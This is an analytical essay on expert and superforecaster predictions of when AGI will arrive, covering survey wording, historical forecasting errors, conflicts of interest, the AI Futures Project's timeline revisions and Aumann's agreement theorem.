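The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median chance of about 80%, and their median year was 2047.

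Without the condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The answers therefore imply a chance of about 40% by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. This happens around 2057, since 62.5% is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065. For superforecasters, the chance is about 40% by 2047.

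These results are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. On a hypothetical panel of three, Ana gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and a 20% chance of coming by 2050 if it comes at all. Ben says 50% and 50%, and Carla says 95% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives chances of AGI by 2050 of 16%, 25% and about 86%, so the true median is 25%. Multiplying the medians is exact if ranking the panellists by how likely they think AGI is gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect it. That seems a reasonable guess for most of the panel, and the Institute could check it by multiplying each panellist's answers before taking the median.

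The other 20% includes the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 and the chance that it exists but most panellists won't accept that it does, so it isn't the probability that AGI is impossible. The panellists might also disagree about what they had been asked. A footnote to the Institute's announcement defines AGI as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and the footnote doesn't mention a limit on cost.

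The Institute had already had trouble with a question about what panellists would agree on. The panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Nobody can measure objectively which description matches best, but the Institute can count votes, so it can score the predictions and reward accurate ones.

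The average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would choose rapid progress. The Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, one panellist might be sure that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everybody will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, though the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose rapid progress.

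One of the Institute's researchers initially defended using probabilities, arguing that the panel's votes would show which description was the best match. The Institute then changed the report. A critic who commented on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, welcomed the correction and noted that the report now says the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The commenter thought another critic, who writes as titotal, had played an important part in the change. The 2026 AGI question avoids the mistake by setting a threshold of half the panel and asking how likely the panel is to cross it.

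Critics also objected to the scenario descriptions. In the "slow" scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could write a song as good as a major label's. One critic thought this was already close to AGI. Calling it slow could suggest to panellists that anything less would be abnormal. The researcher replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so someone who expected less progress could still choose "slow", and that some people had said the slow scenario had already happened. Most panellists may well have understood the question this way, but a reader who sees that many experts expect at least "slow progress" could easily think they expect very little.

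### Doubt about a method and doubt about AGI

In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of researchers said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Their answer was about one method, but it could easily be shortened to the misleading claim that "three-quarters of AI researchers doubt AGI".

Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2050 and thinks that, if scaling fails, another approach has a 60% chance of succeeding by then. She would answer "unlikely" and be counted in the 76%, but her estimate of the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60, or 68%.

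The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. One respondent might take it to mean bigger language models trained in the same way, and another might include all the new training methods that companies were already trying. The first could answer "very unlikely" and the second "likely" even if they made the same predictions about what the companies will build.

In a poll by the news site Cybernews, researchers combined doubt about current methods with early dates for AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, says that Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected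 it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Only 3.9% said it was impossible.

In the same poll, 52.4% of the 103 researchers said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that AGI existed or would arrive within five years. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 researchers must have given both answers. They either thought the breakthrough had already happened or expected it soon. A headline that used only the 52.4% would have made them sound like sceptics about AGI.

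The Cybernews poll is much weaker evidence about researchers in general. Of its 103 respondents, 23 (22.3%) thought AGI exists and four (3.9%) thought it impossible. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, the usual 95% margin of error would put the share of researchers who think AGI exists between about 14% and 30%, and the share who think it impossible between about 2% and 10%. An online poll may be far from a random sample, and the margin of error does not account for who chose to answer. Cybernews also accepted anyone who had published or contributed to a paper on AI, including papers that no journal had reviewed, so respondents could range from a leading expert on language models to a biologist who once helped label images.

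The timing may have affected the answers too. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll, notes that it came out amid the tension that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. Jensen Huang had also announced that AGI had arrived less than a month before the polling began. The new models may have persuaded some researchers, and the publicity may have persuaded others. In either case, the difference between the 2024 and October answers doesn't measure a change of opinion, because AI Impacts asked different people about machines that could do every task, including physical ones.

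### How far apart experts are

Surveys are better at showing how widely opinions vary than at giving a date. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 answers, a quarter of researchers put the chance that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Experts also disagree about narrower questions. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

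Disagreement between experts is different from each expert's own uncertainty, though reports often present both as a range. The panel's dates of 2039 and 2065 for AGI describe how unsure a typical expert is. If every panellist had given exactly those dates, they would have agreed completely while each remained very uncertain. A newspaper that wrote "experts' forecasts range from 2039 to 2065" would misrepresent that shared uncertainty as disagreement.

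Wording can also change an estimate so much that readers learn very little from it. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme example in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Their answers were nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of other rare events for comparison. AI researchers work with probabilities and may be less easily swayed, but their answers about tasks and occupations show that wording affects them too.

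Some findings hold despite both response bias and framing effects. Several hundred of the researchers who replied in 2023 thought it more likely than not that machines would be able to do all human work by 2048, and several hundred others thought there was almost no chance of it. Both groups would still exist even if everyone who didn't reply held a view somewhere in between, and members of both had recently published at leading venues. It is therefore wrong to claim either that no serious researcher expects AGI within a few decades or that the experts agree it is near.

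## What past predictions show about bias in each direction

Surveys record what people expect, and those expectations can later be compared with what happened. If forecasters' interests drive their forecasts, their errors should tend to favor those interests.

A single error can't show this, because it has several causes:

error = shared surprise + effect of interest + everything else

A forecast's error is the predicted date minus the actual one, so a forecast that was too early has a negative error. Part of the error may be shared surprise, meaning developments that nobody foresaw at the time. Suppose that in 2022 executives expected AI to pass some test in 2027, critics expected it in 2031, and AI passed in 2025. Both groups predicted too late a date, the executives by two years and the critics by six. The executives may still have been biased towards early dates, because progress could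 have been faster than even a biased forecast predicted. Subtracting one group's error from the other's removes the shared surprise and leaves a gap of four years. The groups' different stakes could explain that gap, but so could the executives' better knowledge. The useful comparisons are therefore between people with different stakes who answered the same question in the same year, and even those need other evidence to separate the effect of stakes from that of knowledge.

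### The first promises and their critics

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but by 1985 they were still far from able to.

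Simon erred in the direction that suited his interests, since he and his collaborator Allen Newell had written some of the first AI programs and wanted support to write more. He was still right that computers could do both things he predicted in 1957.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. He argued that early success on simple problems was little evidence of future success on hard ones, because people rely on context and a sense of what matters, which programmers couldn't write down as rules. Seymour Papert of MIT replied with a paper subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". AI researchers were delighted when an MIT chess program beat Dreyfus in 1967, although he had said that such programs played badly at the time, not that they could never improve.

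Dreyfus had something to gain too, because his argument made philosophers like him important to the study of intelligence. He was far more accurate than Simon about timing. But he mainly criticized programs that follow explicit rules, and the neural networks that later succeeded work differently, so his record mostly supports doubt about that one method.

James Lighthill had less at stake than either man. He was a mathematician known for his work on fluids, whom Britain's Science Research Council asked to assess AI as an outsider. In his 1973 report, he concluded that the field had not delivered what its researchers had promised. He put much of the blame on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search multiplies as a problem grows. The government then cut support for AI at most British universities. Lighthill also speculated that some men might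 build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. His doubts about general-purpose robots did not depend on that theory, and they held up for decades.

Simon wasn't typical of insiders, although the examples so far fit the view that insiders predict too early and outsiders judge accurately. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working in or near AI on when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces his results. Of the answers it lists, about three in ten were twenty years or less and four in ten were more than fifty, so most of these computer scientists avoided Simon's mistake.

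### The habit of saying twenty years

In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. The experts contradicted one another widely, and as a group their predictions resembled both those of non-experts and old predictions that had already failed.

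Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people, hoping to live to see AI, predict it will arrive shortly before the end of their own expected lives. The predicted dates did not cluster around that time.

Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, which is indirect evidence against a strong effect of career interest. The comparison is imperfect because some non-experts had books or articles to sell. The database also left out people who thought AI too remote to write about, which would make the typical predicted date earlier even if no individual prediction was biased.

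A date twenty years away is convenient, since it is close enough to interest a funder and far enough off that few people will remember it. But an honest forecaster could also give it in every decade. Suppose that AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a constant chance h of arriving in any given year. The median wait is then the t for which

(1 − h)^t = 0.5

If AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, it has about an even chance of arriving within twenty years, whether the forecaster is writing in 1960 or 2010. Fifty years without AI should make the forecaster only slightly less confident that the annual chance was that high, because even at that rate there was an 18% chance that AI would not arrive in those fifty years.

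In their own survey, from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked groups with different commitments when machines would carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI, 2048 among those who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among the 100 most cited AI researchers, of whom 29 replied. The AGI enthusiasts gave the earliest date, as both interest and self-selection would predict. More surprisingly, the theorists' median was two years earlier than that of the most cited researchers, even though many of the theorists were critical of large claims about AI and Dreyfus had been a keynote speaker at their conference.

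People who work in AI don't reliably predict early dates either. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the field's founding workshop, 123 people answered a question about when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Only nine people expected it within 25 years.

### Superforecasters, experts and the Mathematical Olympiad

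The best comparison of people with different stakes comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known.

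Four of them concerned AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
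| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, and the superforecasters, most of whom had no career in AI to protect, did worse than the experts on all four. A reader in 2022 who suspected the experts of hype and lowered their 8.6% forecast would have made it less accurate.

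The Olympiad outcome was 8.6/2.3, or 3.7, times as likely on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes four independent surprises. There was largely one, that language models improved much faster than people expected, so the true weight of evidence for the experts is probably much closer to 3.7 than to 65.

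The climate questions suggest that the AI experts' success may not have come from insight alone. Renewable hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the climate experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the climate experts. In both fields, the experts expected more of their own technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts better in AI and worse in climate technology. Enthusiasm for one's own field would produce this pattern, but two climate questions are few, and the AI experts may also have known things that the superforecasters didn't.

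Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The typical individual in either group was no more accurate than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these short-term questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks, so the Olympiad result is little help in deciding which group to believe about AI in 2100.

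Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI timelines with the Institute, reports that forecasters who gave early dates projected recent progress forward, while those who gave late dates often took a longer view and pointed to some 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. Failures like Simon's may therefore have helped to produce the opposite error in 2022.

### A forecast for December, nearly reached in May

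In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel to forecast METR's "time horizon". An 80% time horizon of three hours means that an AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Institute reported that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

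The experts' figure implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, two forecasters had put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. Continuing that trend from 1.5 hours would have given 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the end of December. The panel was therefore too cautious about a trend anyone could look up. Members of the public were too cautious as well, and few of them can have had a stake in the answer.

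METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the measure on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that gains were still exponential on some abilities. The best model has therefore almost certainly passed 3.4 hours, though by how much is less certain. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that the most powerful models could manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but he inferred this from Anthropic's index of its models' general ability, not from METR's tests.

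The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such figures badly overstate what AI does at work. Using the companies' own records, he calculates that AI reaches 80% success only on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark trend suggests a time horizon of about nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents had a 46% success rate in October on research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These figures deserve some trust, because a company that wants to look close to AGI has little reason to understate them.

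METR's scale also makes some gains look bigger than they were. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's new tests, AI models designed evaluations, and staff judged none of them useful. A forecaster who expected slow progress in 2026 could therefore have been wrong about METR's measure and still roughly right about work that needs judgement.

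### Executives and sceptics with a deadline

Lists of failed predictions are popular with both sides, but they can't show which side is biased, because any such list will show people who said "soon" being too early and people who said "not soon" being too late. A fair test has to select predictions without regard to how they turned out. For example, it could include any forecast made in 2024 or 2025 by the head of an AI company or a prominent sceptic, provided that it named an outcome and a deadline no later than the end of 2026.

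Four well-known forecasts meet this rule, though they are far from a complete list. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. In January 2025 Gary Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive that year. Marcus was right, and Musk's two-year limit has passed. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant, but for the software industry as a whole both dates were too early. In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could "figure out novel insights", and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a good example of such an insight.

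Two of the three executives were too early and none was too late, which fits their interests. 80,000 Hours similarly considers company leaders as a group too optimistic in the past, but also among the most accurate about recent progress. AI researchers in general erred the other way. In 2022, they expected that AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

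Counting only dated predictions favours sceptics, however. "No AGI this year" was a safe prediction in every year from Simon's speech to 2025, so getting it right took no special insight. Sceptics' bolder claims, such as that language models have reached their limits, usually have no date, so most are not counted. A fairer comparison would have both sides give probabilities for the same list of results, including some likely to happen within the year.

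### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up so much to speak freely about OpenAI, now leads the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. The group wants governments to slow or pause that development, so early dates help its cause. It has also published an unusually full record of its changes of mind, including *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The table gives the year by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought there was a 50% chance that AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The April 2026 figures are approximate.

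| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

The group moved its forecast dates later during 2025, as events ran behind the scenario and it corrected its model. Newspapers covered the change in January 2026, and the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The group objected that several articles had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of a new one. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the most likely year, so this comparison made the delay look longer than it was.

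By April the group was moving its dates earlier again, citing faster growth in METR's time horizons and the strength of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their forecasts slightly earlier still in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but admitted that nobody knew which time horizon, if any, would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers.

The sharp change came on 10 November, in response to a report on Anthropic by METR, whose researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Infobae's Spanish-language account, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they found that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1 + 0.8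 × 0.9, or 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrived at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029. They tried several methods of estimating the date. Projecting Anthropic's recent progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and projecting staff's own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Rerunning their old model and keeping only the versions that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027.

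The evidence has serious weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence, and it invited METR in while preparing to sell shares. METR warned that the true acceleration could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that its index measures tasks that are easy to check. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR, however, is confident that growth in computing power does not explain much of it.

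The group's record is mixed evidence of bias. It kept publishing later dates in 2025, which a campaigner who cared only about urgency would not have done. Kokotajlo's career also allows a rough version of the best test for bias, which is whether people's views change when they join or leave a company. His median moved from 2029 to 2027 in the year he joined OpenAI, which was also the year ChatGPT was released, and it stayed at 2027 for months after he left. The largest change, from about 2050 to 2030, came in 2020, before he worked there, so holding shares in OpenAI can explain little of the movement in his forecasts.

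Lifland's forecasts suggest that correcting for other people's bias can introduce errors of its own. In 2021 he assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates, and settled on 2060. A year later he admitted that he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. He also says he moved to 2035 in 2024 at least partly because he had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner. He may have learned from them, or he may have conformed.

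People with quite different interests missed the acceleration too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected much of it, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks the companies had been saying this for months and that outsiders should have listened. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

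The warnings in November were less independent than they sounded. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, and points out that they belong to a small community and that Cotra and Christiano are married. All three spoke within weeks of the same heavily redacted report. If 2027 ends without an AI that can replace the best researchers, the six people who signed the AI Futures Project's update will all have been wrong in the direction that suits their cause. That should count as roughly one error rather than six, because they relied on the same evidence.

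## What experts disagree about when interests are set aside

Kokotajlo and Mowshowitz both read METR's November report on Anthropic and still disagree about how likely AI is to take over AI research in 2027. Neither sells AI, so money is a poor explanation for the difference. The disagreement may not mean that one of them is reasoning badly, although two honest people who pool their evidence might be expected to agree.

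### Why honest people should not agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann made this intuition precise. Two people start with the same prior probabilities, then each sees some evidence and updates correctly. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

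Aumann's illustration uses a coin that may be weighted. Suppose that Ruth and Omar both start out thinking every possible weighting equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. After seeing h heads in n tosses, a person with that prior should put the chance of heads on the next toss at

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

Ruth gets heads, so her probability is 2/3. Omar gets tails, so his is 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know there was one head and one tail, so both say 1/2, although neither described their toss.

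Agreement takes longer if neither knows how many tosses the other had. Three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3, so Omar can't tell how much evidence Ruth's number is based on. They may have to revise and announce their estimates several times, but the theorem implies that the process continues until the estimates match.

The proof is short. Let C be the set of situations that their common knowledge leaves open, and let A be the event they are estimating. Ruth's probability for A is the same number, q₁, whatever she has privately seen within C, so it would still be q₁ if she knew only that she was somewhere in C. By the same reasoning, Omar's would be q₂. But two people with the same prior who know only C must give the same answer:

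q₁ = P(A | C) = q₂

In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that typical disagreements are dishonest. They mean that people break standards of reasoning they expect others to follow, not that people lie. Their argument starts from work showing that Aumann's result still holds when most of his assumptions are relaxed. For example, people need not be perfectly rational or certain that they have understood each other. If they think a misunderstanding is unlikely, their estimates should differ only slightly.

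When two people who reason well exchange estimates, neither can predict whether the other's next estimate will be above or below the one they have just given, because they would already have adjusted for anything predictable. Yet anyone who follows the AGI debate can predict that Marcus's next estimate of when AGI will arrive will be later than Brockman's. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, likewise observe that people draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence and keep disagreeing even when they all know that they disagree.

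Cowen and Hanson argue that people disagree because they assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise this habit in others but rarely notice it in themselves. It could sustain disagreement about AGI without favouring either side, because confidence in their own judgement leads people to keep whatever view they started with, and that view may have come from an employer or a field of study.

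### What the theorem leaves out

Aumann's result depends mainly on the assumption of equal priors. He noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, which might count against the assumption, but not conclusively, because they may suspect each other of systematic biases. People with different priors can update perfectly and still disagree. Suppose a sceptic gives near-term AGI a 5% chance and a believer gives it 50%. Both then see a result that is four times as likely if AGI is near. By the odds rule, the sceptic moves to about 17% and the believer to 80%. The gap has grown from 45 percentage points to 63, although neither made a mistake. A result 100 times as likely if AGI is near would instead narrow the gap, moving them to 84% and 99%.

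Cowen and Hanson reply that people should ask where their priors came from. If someone who thinks AGI is achievable would have been a sceptic after studying linguistics instead of computer science, they need a reason to trust the influence of one degree over the other. Asking where a prior came from is a good response to anyone who appeals to intuition about AGI, though economists and philosophers still disagree about which differences in priors are rational.

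A second reply is that some evidence can't be shared. Company researchers have used models that nobody outside has seen, and Anthropic removed much of METR's best evidence before publication. But the theorem only requires people to share honest estimates, not evidence. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers people who want to reason ideally but lack the computing power. If they knowingly disagree about a fact, and their estimates pass some simple tests of consistency, they must also disagree about how far one of them errs on average, which private evidence about the world can't settle.

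Outsiders can't tell whether an insider's estimate is honest. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that whatever makes evidence hard to share can also make it hard for honest estimates to become common knowledge. A conflict of interest can therefore prolong a disagreement even when it has biased nobody. For example, an Anthropic researcher may sincerely and correctly report that progress is fast, but a listener who knows that the researcher owns shares in the company may reasonably discount the report.

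The theorem also applies only when people are estimating the same event. Huang's definition of AGI involves a billion-dollar company, while the forecasting panel's requires a system that beats professionals in every desk job, so they could give very different probabilities while disagreeing only about what "AGI" means.

### Whether current methods are enough

Experts who agreed on a definition of AGI would still have plenty to argue about. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts the premises of those arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Moral premises don't affect feasibility, since AGI could be possible whether or not anyone should build it. The hardest disputes about feasibility are causal, because they concern what more training, money or time will produce.

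Brockman thinks text-based models will lead to AGI. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the Indian company AiEnsured, doubts it. Around the time of Google's 2026 developer conference, Hassabis forecast that AGI would arrive in 2029 or 2030. When NDTV asked Padmanabhuni about this forecast, he said that transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models, can't reproduce some realistic human behaviour on their own and need "activity models" of how people act. He also said that original training data is shrinking as AI-generated material spreads.

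Events have weakened the argument that a shortage of training data will stop progress. Elon Musk said at the start of 2025 that companies had used up the sum of human knowledge for training the year before, but the proofs of 2026 came after that supposed limit. Companies can make new training material from problems whose answers a computer can check, so running out of human writing need not stop progress in mathematics or programming. Padmanabhuni's concern is stronger for subjects where computers can't check the quality of the training material.

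The same is true of LeCun's argument that errors multiply. If a model has a chance e of making a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of completing n steps without one is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, the model completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. But if it catches and repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes, the error rate falls to 0.01%, and it completes 500 steps 95% of the time. A system whose mistakes accumulated would have had no realistic chance of completing the 17-million-line Riemann proof. LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it now applies mainly to work where mistakes go undetected.

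Some of this dispute is about what counts as scaling. Besides building larger models, companies now train models to reason, let them think for longer and give them software for working through long tasks. Whether someone says scaling failed or worked can depend on whether they count these as new ideas or as current methods. The 76% of researchers who doubted scaling in the AAAI survey may have included people who hold either view. To disagree about more than the label, a sceptic would have to name an ability that none of these methods will produce by a given year. No sound proof establishes such a limit, since the claimed proof that human-like learning is intractable has a serious flaw.

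### Work that is hard to grade

Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast when AI will replace researchers partly by extrapolating from measures that consist largely of easily checked tasks. Naam objects that such measures badly overstate what AI does at work. The two sides disagree about how far success in mathematics and coding carries over to tasks such as choosing a research question or judging whether a product is good.

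A calculation shows why the two kinds of work might differ. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. In mathematics, Lean can identify the attempt that worked. If nobody can tell which of 500 business plans are good, the model has to choose one at random, and its chance of success is still 1%.

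The believer's best reply is that models trained on checkable problems also learn general habits, such as breaking a task into parts and looking for their own mistakes. Between March and October, OpenAI's research agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours. This is some evidence for the reply, depending on how many of those tasks were easy to grade. But in METR's new tests, AI models designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Naam could therefore still be right, but anyone who argued that AI could never produce important new mathematics was wrong. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that, in the panel's first year, the median expert gave AI only a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

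In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up at least threefold before 2029. They defined this as a two-year period with as much growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

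METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, shrinking the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. Supposing that AI had beaten people on a set of day-long research tasks was much less informative, partly because many participants expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. With only 18 people, the medians could easily have been different. Still, AI's performance on the month-long projects is a good crux, and METR's disappointing results with AI-designed evaluations suggest that AI had not outperformed researchers on such projects by November 2026.

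The participants disagreed more persistently about consequences. They estimated the chance of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they supposed a tenfold acceleration.

### Learning on the job and working by hand

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who called language models general in 2023, required only abilities that nobody had directly trained. A system could meet that standard yet, unlike a typical employee, learn nothing from its first month in an office.

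This year's results have made part of the sceptical case out of date. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, whose rules the player has to discover, rose from below 1% in the spring to 62.7% by September. Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning, which suggests that notes stored outside a model can partly substitute for learning. But a puzzle is much shorter than a job, in which an employee may spend a year finding out which clients are difficult and which rules matter. A better test would give an AI and a new human recruit the same job for six months and compare their work in the first and last weeks.

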